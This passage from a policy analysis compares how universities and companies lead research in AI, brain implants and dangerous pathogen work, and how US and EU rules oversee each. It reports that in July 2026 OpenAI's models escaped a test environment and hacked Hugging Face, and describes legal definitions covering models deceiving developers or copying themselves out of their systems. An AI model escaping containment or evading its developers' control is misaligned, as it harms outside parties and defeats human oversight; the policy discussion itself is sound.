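| Precision Neuroscience | Company | On the brain's surface | Two clinical trials under way in 2025 |
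| Neuracle | Company | Outside the brain's outer membrane | Approved for sale in China in March 2026 |

Paradromics depends on a university hospital, as Neuralink does in London. Neurosurgeons at University of Michigan Health implanted the first device in Paradromics' trial, as Fromson reports for Michigan Medicine.

Neuracle, a Shanghai company, was the first to win approval for commercial use of an implantable brain-computer interface (BCI). China's health insurance authority gave the device a billing code within 48 hours, according to *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* (Platt, 2026). The NSCEB, a commission that the US Congress created to study biotechnology and national security, treats the approval in *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) as a sign that China can reach the market faster. The United States has no implantable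 BCI on sale. Paradromics, a competitor with an obvious interest, calls the situation more nuanced in *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S*. It has a point, because Neuracle's electrodes do not enter the brain. The approval puts Neuracle ahead commercially but does not show that its device can match the best university results.

### Who pays for implant research

Most of the public money behind the published research has come from the US government, mainly through its BRAIN Initiative, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the military research agency DARPA. Dohle and colleagues counted the funders named in papers, rather than the dollars they gave, and found that industry's share fell from 37.5% in 2005–2009 to 8.2% in 2020–2024. Meanwhile, private investment grew sharply. Neuralink alone raised $600 million in May 2025, at a valuation of $9 billion, according to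 Platt.

Papers are therefore a poor measure of company activity in this field, as they are in AI. Dohle and colleagues suggest that companies publish less because they concentrate on a few products, run larger trials and face more regulatory work. Some also announce results through blogs and live streams instead of journals. Dohle and colleagues argue that academic grants remain indispensable for ideas too risky to attract private investors. This is plausible, since public money paid for much of the basic research on speech that companies developing speech implants can now build on.

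Trials are also difficult to assign to one sector. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues list a trial in Lausanne under the city's technical university, while a 2026 review, *Recent applications of neural interfaces in musculoskeletal disorders*, lists the same registered trial under a company, Onward Medical. The review also lists BrainGate's current trial under Blackrock, although academic investigators lead it. Blackrock supplies the electrodes, and 38 of the 67 participants in the earlier count had its arrays. University implant researchers depend on its product much as academic AI researchers depend on Meta's Llama models.

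BCI research probably stayed in universities longer than AI research did because a record-breaking BCI result can come from one patient, a few purchased electrode arrays and good software, while a record-breaking AI model usually needs a data centre. The enormous fixed costs in BCI come later, from manufacturing a reliable device and testing it in enough people to satisfy a regulator, and companies took over at roughly that stage.

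### Who works on dangerous pathogens

Biologists handle the most dangerous pathogens in biosafety level 4 laboratories, where they wear sealed suits or keep the pathogens in sealed cabinets, and filters clean the air before it leaves the building. In the United States, federal agencies run several of these laboratories, including those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Army at Fort Detrick. Universities, including the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston and Boston University, run others. The main one outside government and universities is at the Texas Biomedical Research Institute in San Antonio, a private nonprofit that receives federal grants.

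The best-known gain-of-function experiments were also done at universities. In 2011, teams at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Both had funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Companies have little commercial reason to do such experiments, which produce nothing to sell, but vaccine and drug companies do have reasons to work with dangerous pathogens.

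Much less is known about who does the work at biosafety level 3, which has far more laboratories. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2009 that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the United States had. The Federal Select Agent Program registers US sites that hold certain pathogens and toxins, and most of these sites belong to governments or academic institutions. But a diagnostic laboratory that stores one listed bacterium counts the same as an institute that engineers viruses, so the number of sites doesn't show how much of the work each sector does.

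There appears to be no reliable public count of dangerous gain-of-function research by sector. The reports that the 2026 US policy requires might eventually provide a partial count, if the government published the totals. Universities and governments probably do most of this work, but their share may look larger than it is because they publish more and have to report more.

### Who builds biological AI models and makes DNA

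Both private and university labs build biological AI models. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, built the protein model ESM3. Epoch AI's list of notable models probably includes too few of these specialised systems to give a reliable breakdown by sector.

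The Evo models show why such a split would be difficult anyway. They learn patterns in DNA much as language models learn patterns in text, and can write new sequences. The Arc Institute, a private nonprofit in California, released Evo 2 in 2025, having developed it with the chip company Nvidia and researchers at Stanford and two University of California campuses. Although Arc is private, one of the project's leaders, Brian Hie, is a Stanford professor. Training Evo 2 took more than 2,000 GPUs, far more than most university groups can use, so the university scientists relied on Arc and Nvidia for computing power.

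Also in 2025, researchers at Arc and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses do not infect people, and Evo's developers had excluded viruses of humans, other animals and plants from its training data, but the experiment is still frontier work that bears on risk.

The supply of synthetic DNA is more clearly commercial. A researcher usually sends a sequence to a company such as Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies or GenScript, which makes the DNA and ships it back. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity by their own estimate. That figure excludes DNA that laboratories make for themselves on benchtop machines.

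A single biology project can involve several sectors. In 2018, scientists at the University of Alberta, a public university, reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Tonix, a drug company, helped pay for the work, and a commercial supplier made the DNA, the project's most important ingredient. A count by laboratory would still put the whole project under universities.

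The table sets the three fields side by side, with biology divided into its main activities.

| Field | Who does the frontier work? | Who pays? | How sure can we be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Companies build nearly all the most capable models; universities contribute methods | Investors and customers for the models; largely public grants for university work | Very sure about models, less so about methods |
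| Implanted BCIs | Universities for most published speech and movement results; companies for commercial devices and the fastest-growing trials | Mostly governments for university work; investors for companies | Fairly sure up to 2024; later figures come largely from companies |
| Pathogen research | Mostly governments and universities | Mostly governments | Fairly sure for US biosafety level 4 laboratories; unsure about the rest |
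| Biological AI models | Companies, nonprofits and universities, often together | Investors, donors and public grants | Unsure, because the evidence is a set of prominent examples |
| Synthetic DNA | Mostly companies | Customers, including publicly funded laboratories | Fairly sure that companies dominate, but not by how much |

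## Oversight that comes with public research money

Conditions attached to grants govern most American university science. An agency that pays for research can usually set terms for it without a new law from Congress. The United States therefore oversees much university research in detail but sometimes hardly oversees the same work at a company.

### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

By the early 1970s biologists could splice DNA from one species into another, and some worried about making a dangerous organism by accident. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated hazard. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned that principle into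 its Guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976. Laboratories that ignored the Guidelines could lose their NIH funding.

Genentech, an early biotechnology company, started in the same year. Congress considered several bills that would have extended the NIH Guidelines to industry but passed none. Companies generally followed the Guidelines anyway, and NIH set up a voluntary scheme that let them submit projects for review while protecting their trade secrets. They had good reason to cooperate because an accident could have revived the bills.

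Asilomar, often cited as proof that scientists can regulate themselves, is weaker evidence that companies would voluntarily follow expensive rules, because the early fears about recombinant DNA proved exaggerated and NIH soon began to relax the Guidelines. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever funded the work. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so the rule evidently did not keep companies away.

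The Guidelines are still a condition of NIH awards, according to NIH's comparison of its current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026). An NIH-supported institution that works with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews the experiments and their containment. The committee's reviews also cover privately funded projects at the same institution. It does not have to review work on a natural, unmodified pathogen, however dangerous, because the requirement applies only to genetic engineering.

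NIH proposed to close that gap in August 2026. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover natural agents that cause human disease, toxins and most genetically modified organisms. It would apply to any institution that receives NIH money, including its projects that NIH does not fund. It would also loosen some rules, for example by letting one committee member approve certain lower-risk experiments on the committee's behalf. NIH took comments until 19 October and asked, among other things, how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund, a problem much like the one it faced in the 1970s.

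### The Common Rule and its review boards

The rules on human research came out of the Tuskegee scandal. For 40 years, until 1972, US Public Health Service researchers observed Black men with syphilis and left them untreated, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that required review boards at institutions seeking federal health research grants. In 1991 more than a dozen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared regulation, known as the Common Rule.

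The Common Rule applies to research that involves human subjects and is conducted or supported by a federal agency that has adopted the rule. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher gathers information or biological samples by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information or samples the researcher uses. Some low-risk studies, including many surveys, are exempt.

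An IRB must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. The board weighs risks against benefits and checks that the researchers have minimised the risks, will choose participants fairly and will obtain informed consent. Since a 2017 revision, the Common Rule no longer requires yearly re-review of most minimal-risk studies, though the FDA's rules still do.

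In 2015 the agencies working on that revision proposed much wider coverage, which would have included every clinical trial at an institution with federal money for human research, even if a private sponsor paid for the trial, unless the FDA already regulated it. They dropped the proposal from the final rule. It would have made little difference to companies, because a company without federal research money would still not have been covered.

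Trials can fall outside both the Common Rule and FDA oversight when a private sponsor tests something other than a medical product, such as a surgical technique, a diet or a form of psychotherapy. In an analysis of nearly 24,000 trials published in the medical journal JAMA, an estimated 5% to 16%, or roughly 1,200 to 3,800, were covered by neither. The range is presumably wide because some trials' records did not show whether they were covered. The figures describe past trials, and changes in funding since then could have raised or lowered them. They also cover only clinical trials, so they leave out the experiments that technology companies run on their users.

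Facebook ran one of those experiments in January 2012, altering the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether other people's emotions affected their own. Two of the three researchers did their part at Cornell University, whose review board decided that it did not need to review the project because Facebook had carried out the experiment itself. When the resulting paper caused an outcry in 2014, the journal's editor noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. A university group with a federal grant for the same experiment would have needed its board's approval beforehand, or a ruling that the study was exempt.

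The gap is narrower in practice than in law. Many universities have a policy of sending all their human research to an IRB, and most medical journals expect evidence of ethical review. Maryland requires all human research in the state to follow the federal standard, regardless of funding. A company that does not want to publish and works in a state without such a law faces little of this pressure.

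### The 2026 policy, step by step

Biology has its own rules for research that could harm people outside the laboratory. A new policy on such research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months. It is dated 20 July 2026, but the White House released it on 28 July, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

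Earlier policies relied largely on lists of pathogens. The new one asks researchers to judge what an experiment might do. Research on a biological agent is dangerous gain-of-function research if it passes two tests. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
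- disrupting a useful immune response or making a vaccine less effective;
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research must be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society. The United States Government's example is an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system stops working properly. Damage to farming, the economy, national security or the environment also counts. An information hazard, which is the risk that true information will spread to people who could do harm with it, can count too. Research on a perfectly contained virus could therefore still meet the definition because of what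 people could learn from the resulting paper.

Federal agencies may not fund research that passes both tests. They need a special review before they can fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could result in one of the listed outcomes and in serious harm. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, but not if they think it technically possible and highly unlikely. The policy puts no numbers on "substantial" or "non-trivial", so two competent committees could easily classify the same experiment differently.

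A scientist who wants federal money for such work goes through these steps:

1. Before applying, the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the investigator prepares an initial analysis of risks and benefits with the institution's review entity, a committee of at least five life-science experts with no conflict of interest.
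3. If an agency is considering the proposal, the two prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan has to change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. Better containment alone is not enough.
4. A single government-wide review body studies the material and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the institution's review entity checks the work at least once a year.

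Scientists must keep assessing their work after it starts. If an experiment may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

The first step is the weakest, because the person who wants the grant makes the initial judgement. The institution must confirm that judgement, and the agency then reviews it. The government-wide body may also audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, but the policy sets no minimum. The policy calls this body an "independent third-party" reviewer. It will be independent of the scientists, but funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it.

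An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for federal life-science money for up to five years. A violation by one grant holder may count as a violation by the employer, which gives a university a strong reason to watch its staff. New grant terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that act, the government can recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly obtains money by deception, and whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf.

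The policy takes effect in stages, counted from 20 July 2026. The government-wide review body was due by 18 October and agency guidance by 17 November, although another passage allows 180 days for the guidance instead of 120. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities and training. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline for guidance and extends the 2025 pause on projects NIH had already flagged until the agency's own requirements are ready.

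Microbiologists have objected that the definitions are too broad. The American Society for Microbiology argued that shutting down some of the listed categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. The objection has some merit, because scientists developing a vaccine may need to know how a virus could escape it. The policy does allow for essential medical products and for faster review in emergencies, but how much it allows will depend on how reviewers interpret "substantial risk".

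### Private money at a funded university

It is hard to say whether the policy covers a privately funded project at a university with federal grants. The university must find, evaluate and report such work or risk losing its federal money.

The ban and the government-wide review are narrower. According to its heading, the table of prohibited and reviewable categories covers federally funded research, and the review body considers only projects that an agency might fund. For dangerous work without federal funding, the policy only encourages institutions to adopt plans for preventing and stopping it. The most natural reading is that a university must find and report such a project but may let it continue. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, also reads these provisions as creating oversight and reporting duties but not a general ban on privately funded work.

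Some passages could be read more strictly. Universities must write procedures for "identifying and addressing" all kinds of dangerous research on their premises, and an agency could decide that addressing it means stopping it. The executive order, which remains in force, also calls for a grant term requiring recipients to certify that they do not operate, take part in or fund certain research. The sentence seems aimed at work in foreign countries, but its grammar is loose enough that a cautious university lawyer might worry it also covers domestic work. The 2026 policy omits that certification from its list of grant terms.

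NIH has interpreted its authority broadly before. Its 2025 notice suspended "funding and other support" for dangerous gain-of-function projects, including unfunded collaborations, according to the University of Maine's research compliance page. A university that depends on NIH for hundreds of other projects is unlikely to risk those grants for one private sponsor, so it may forgo some experiments that the written rules permit.

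The policy defines research institutions to include corporations and partnerships, so a biotechnology start-up with one federal life-science grant has the same duty to evaluate and report as a large university.

### Research without federal money

Laboratories with no federal funding face no general ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) finds no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which applies to anyone who possesses, uses or transfers the pathogens and toxins on its list. The programme requires registration, background checks and inspections, and some breaches are crimes. But it may not cover an engineered virus that is not on the list.

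Earlier policies did not cover dangerous gain-of-function research that has no federal funding. The executive order was supposed to change that. It gave the White House science office 180 days, until about 1 November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" such research. Where existing law was too weak, officials were to send the president a legislative proposal by the same deadline.

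No such strategy appears to have been published. The July 2026 policy assigned the subject to an interagency working group that "will" explore regulation, legislation or other measures. On 17 November 2026, when the strategy was more than a year overdue, the law firm Jones Day (2026) described that work as still to come. The delay may have partly legal causes, since the president can set conditions for federal grants alone but needs Congress for most restrictions on what a private laboratory does with its own money.

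The government's new rules on synthetic DNA, released on 5 November 2026, have the same limit. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that organisations with federal life-science funding will have to buy from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify who their customers are, send orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) to a screener that a federal standards agency has checked, and report flagged orders to the authorities. The policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances.

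These purchasing rules could protect more than federally funded research, because a supplier that wants university customers may find it simplest to screen everyone's orders. But a private laboratory can still choose a supplier outside the approved list, and the people most worth screening have the strongest reason to do so. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the system to all buyers and that a suitable text already exists.

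Oversight can apply regardless of who funds the research. The European Union's directive on genetically modified micro-organisms requires anyone who uses them in a laboratory, whether at a company or a university, to assess the risks and generally to notify a national authority. But the directive was written for genetic engineering as a whole and has no equivalent of the American definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

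### Why these rules barely affect AI

Most AI training falls outside this system, even when a university does it with public money. A group that trains a language model on published text has no human subjects as the Common Rule defines them. The university's IRB may review a study in which volunteers use the finished model, but it does not normally review whether the group should train the model, how capable the model should be or who should get a copy.

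Even if the board did see the project, its review would leave out the long-range effects of applying new knowledge, which the Common Rule and the FDA's rules both exclude. The exclusion is reasonable in that a board of local volunteers has no special skill at predicting social change, and one that tried could block research for political reasons. For AI, however, those effects are often the main risk, so the exclusion removes most of what a reviewer would want to examine. Federal AI grants also have no general counterpart to the biosafety committee.

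Stanford University tried to fill the gap with its Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist there, and colleagues described in a 2021 article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Like the oversight that comes with public research money, the review is a condition of funding, but it addresses harm to society. Researchers applying to a participating grant programme write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and can send it back for more work. Researchers receive the money only after the process is complete.

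The first year's trial covered 41 proposals to a Stanford programme for AI research. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the involvement of people the research would affect, misuse by others, and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, all respondents said they would be willing to submit future projects, and 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their research.

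These results are encouraging evidence that academics will tolerate such a review, which had been in real doubt. They are weaker evidence about safety. The survey was small (the 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%) and relied on researchers' own impressions. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that skipped the review or followed them long enough to see whether they did less harm. The panel also has no control beyond the grant, so a professor could pay for the same project from another source. The companies that train nearly all the most capable models never apply for this money.

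### What outsiders can find out

Public money also brings some disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, including NIH's copies of successful grant applications, with confidential parts removed. The Act does not apply directly to universities. State public-records laws usually cover public universities such as Berkeley but not private ones such as Stanford, and many states exempt unpublished research. Public access to a project's records can therefore depend more on whether the university is public than on who funded the work.

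Funders also require disclosure. NIH lists its grants in a public database with a summary of each project. Since July 2025, scientists it funds have had to make their accepted manuscripts free to read on the day of publication. They must also post the results of NIH-funded clinical trials in a public register. Outside clinical trials, however, scientists can often leave disappointing or alarming results unpublished, much as companies can.

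Biosafety records have become easier for the public to see. Institutions under the NIH Guidelines must post the minutes of biosafety committee meetings held since 1 June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. They must report significant accidents to NIH within 30 days, or immediately if someone may have been exposed in a high-containment laboratory. The public can request these reports. Under the August 2026 draft, institutions would have to post every incident report on their own websites, including reports of minor accidents that they would no longer have to send to NIH. That would make universities' accidents much more visible than those of companies with no NIH funding, which matters when comparing their records.

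A separate law requires colleges and universities to report gifts from and contracts with a foreign source that total $250,000 or more in a calendar year, according to the National Law Review's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities*. On 1 October 2026 the Association of American Universities sued over the government's plan to publish donors' names despite its promise not to, and a judge temporarily blocked the release of names not already public. The law does not require universities to report domestic sponsors, and it does not apply to companies.

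The public may learn less about the most dangerous biology research than the executive order intended. The order called for a public source of information about gain-of-function programmes and, as far as the law allows, for the reporting of privately funded ones. Under the 2026 policy, the government-wide review body will publish a yearly report on its recommendations, but those concern projects seeking federal money. Reports of private projects go to funding agencies and then to senior White House officials, and the policy does not require anyone to publish even a total. It makes sense to keep methods secret when the information is dangerous, but a yearly count by sector would reveal little and would help to establish how much of this work private sponsors pay for.

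### One experiment in three laboratories

Suppose a team wants to alter a highly pathogenic bird flu virus to learn which changes would let it infect a new host, and experts agree the project meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The virus is on the select agent list, so all three laboratories in the table must register and accept inspections, but their other federal duties depend on funding.

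| | Funded university, NIH grant | Same university, private sponsor | Company with no federal funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the 2026 policy stop it? | Yes, NIH may not pay for it | Apparently not, though the university may refuse | No |
| Who must check whether it is dangerous gain-of-function research? | The investigator, the university and NIH | The investigator and the university | Nobody, under this policy |
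| Who must review the containment? | The university's biosafety committee | The university's biosafety committee | Nobody under the NIH Guidelines; select agent inspectors still check safety |
| Who must hear about it? | NIH, in the grant application | The university's main federal funder, once a year | The select agent programme |
| What can the public see? | Usually nothing, if NIH rejects the application | Committee minutes; the annual report may stay confidential | What the company chooses to publish |
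| What is the penalty for ignoring the policy? | Loss of federal funding, and up to five years' ineligibility | The same, for failing to evaluate or report the work | Possibly, ineligibility for federal money later |

The team on the university's private project could start and finish the experiment before any federal funder learned of it through this policy, because the report to the government is annual. The biosafety committee would see the experiment earlier, but its usual task is to decide whether the containment is adequate. It might approve a well-contained experiment without asking whether anyone should have the results.

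If the experts thought the project was only potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, NIH could fund it after the government-wide review, probably in a modified form. The private sponsor could still pay for the original version at the university, which would have to evaluate and report it. The company could do the original version itself without evaluating or reporting it.

Oversight also depends on the virus. If the team used one that was not on the select agent list, the two university projects would still face the same funding rules. The company, however, would no longer have to register with the select agent programme or admit its inspectors. Most of the law that still applied to it would be general law on workplace safety, transport and liability, plus any state or city rules.

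## Laws and disclosure for companies building frontier AI

Companies that build frontier AI face laws written for them, but most of these laws are very new and require disclosure rather than permission. As of December 2026, rules are in force in California and the European Union, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed nothing comparable. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he blamed politicians captive to interests that profit from "the industry having no regulation", Capitol News Illinois reported. That phrase roughly described federal law on AI catastrophes, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were already regulated in California, where they all have their headquarters.

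### Which developers the laws cover

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to foundation models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same two thresholds. A company that only builds products on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

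Few universities could reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a team with 2,000 chips, roughly the number used to train the Evo 2 biology model, would need about four years to reach it. An academic with the typical four chips would need nearly 2,000 years. The threshold therefore leaves universities out of the state laws whether or not the laws exempt them.

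The EU's thresholds are much lower. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models placed on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. On the same assumption about chips, a university group with 32 of them could reach that threshold in three months. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

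| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the most duties? | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What must they publish? | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | A summary of the training content |
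| What goes to officials? | Summaries of risk from internal use | Same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Same as New York | Notice of a systemic-risk model; technical documents on request |
| How soon must they report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Without undue delay |
| Does it protect whistleblowers? | Yes, mainly safety staff | Not in this act | Yes, mainly safety staff | Yes, through a separate EU directive |
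| Must they have an independent audit? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When does it start? | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

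The state laws use a revenue threshold to define large developers. California's legislature reasonably wanted to spare smaller companies "behind the frontier", but revenue is a poor measure of how near the frontier a company is. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train the world's most capable model without becoming a large developer. It would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would not need a safety framework or have to publish its risk assessments. All three acts also reserve their main civil penalties for large developers.

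Outsiders would also struggle to tell who has crossed the computing threshold, because companies rarely publish how much computing they use. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend improvements to the definitions each year, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them. From 2027, New York and Illinois will help a little by publishing lists of the large developers that have registered.

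### What the companies must disclose

In California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes ordinary fraud, bias, and harm that builds up over thousands of small cases.

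Developers must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. A small frontier developer's report need only give details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which most companies would publish anyway. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must generally explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

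None of the three state acts requires a company to publish its code, the number of parameters in a model or the size of its training data. A separate California law, which SB 53's preamble summarises, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. The EU requires a public summary of the training content. These rules may help authors and artists find out whether a company used their work, but neither would give an outsider enough information to reproduce a model.

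Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring a yearly audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move away from relying solely on developers' reports about themselves. The auditor must see unredacted material, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

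Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the act and its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and an unfavourable report does not block a release. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it carefully. The audit should still be useful, because it will test whether the company has done the safety work it describes. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them.

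Information can also come from whistleblowers. In California and Illinois, a frontier developer may not punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the new protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, and all employees in New York, must rely on general whistleblower law. The acts protect reports to officials or to people inside the company, but not to journalists.

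### Incidents that fall outside the definition

The state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define narrowly. A stolen model or a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

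In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. SB 53's deception clause might apply, since OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack rather than their willingness to deceive the company, but this is legally debatable. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the best-known AI incident of the year. A month later, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

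The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models fits the case better. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They have five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the developer's systems, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, even if no one has been injured.

The public may never learn which company reported an incident. California, New York and Illinois exempt these reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. Anyone can request a university's biosafety incident reports from NIH, so the university system is considerably more open in this respect. Secrecy makes sense while a company is still fixing a security flaw, but it is harder to justify two years later.

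### How the laws treat research

Of the three states, only New York explicitly exempts universities. The text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate excludes accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also excludes Empire AI, a computing consortium that serves New York universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's law has no equivalent exemption. Illinois' act has none either, although it defines a "person" in terms of nongovernmental organisations, which might exclude state universities but not private ones.

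New York's exemption for academic research at universities makes no practical difference while universities cannot train a model with 10²⁶ operations. It could matter if the cost of computing keeps falling or a public consortium buys enough chips. A nonprofit institute would then have to report a dangerous incident within 72 hours, while a university with an identical model would not. The phrase "academic research" also leaves room for dispute over whether the exemption covers a professor's joint project with a company.

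*New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent between about $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against New York's RAISE Act. The advertisements may have reached more than two million people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much-amended version of the bill in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It is hard to credit such a small campaign with the change, but universities that depend on companies for models and money may not be neutral about how to regulate those companies.

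The EU's AI Act has two exclusions for research, which apply to company and university labs alike. The first covers models that a lab develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, so a university can lose it by offering its model for general use. The second covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Open-source models that don't qualify for either exclusion still get lighter documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

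The EU's AI Act is unclear about models that a company keeps for itself. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, states that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If a company used such a model only to speed up its own research and never released it, the company could claim the exemption, but the Commission could argue that the duties still apply because of the systemic risk.

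The state laws are clearer and stronger on internal use. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. In California the company can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York it needs the regulator's agreement. The summaries are confidential in all three states.

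### Why a release date is a poor trigger

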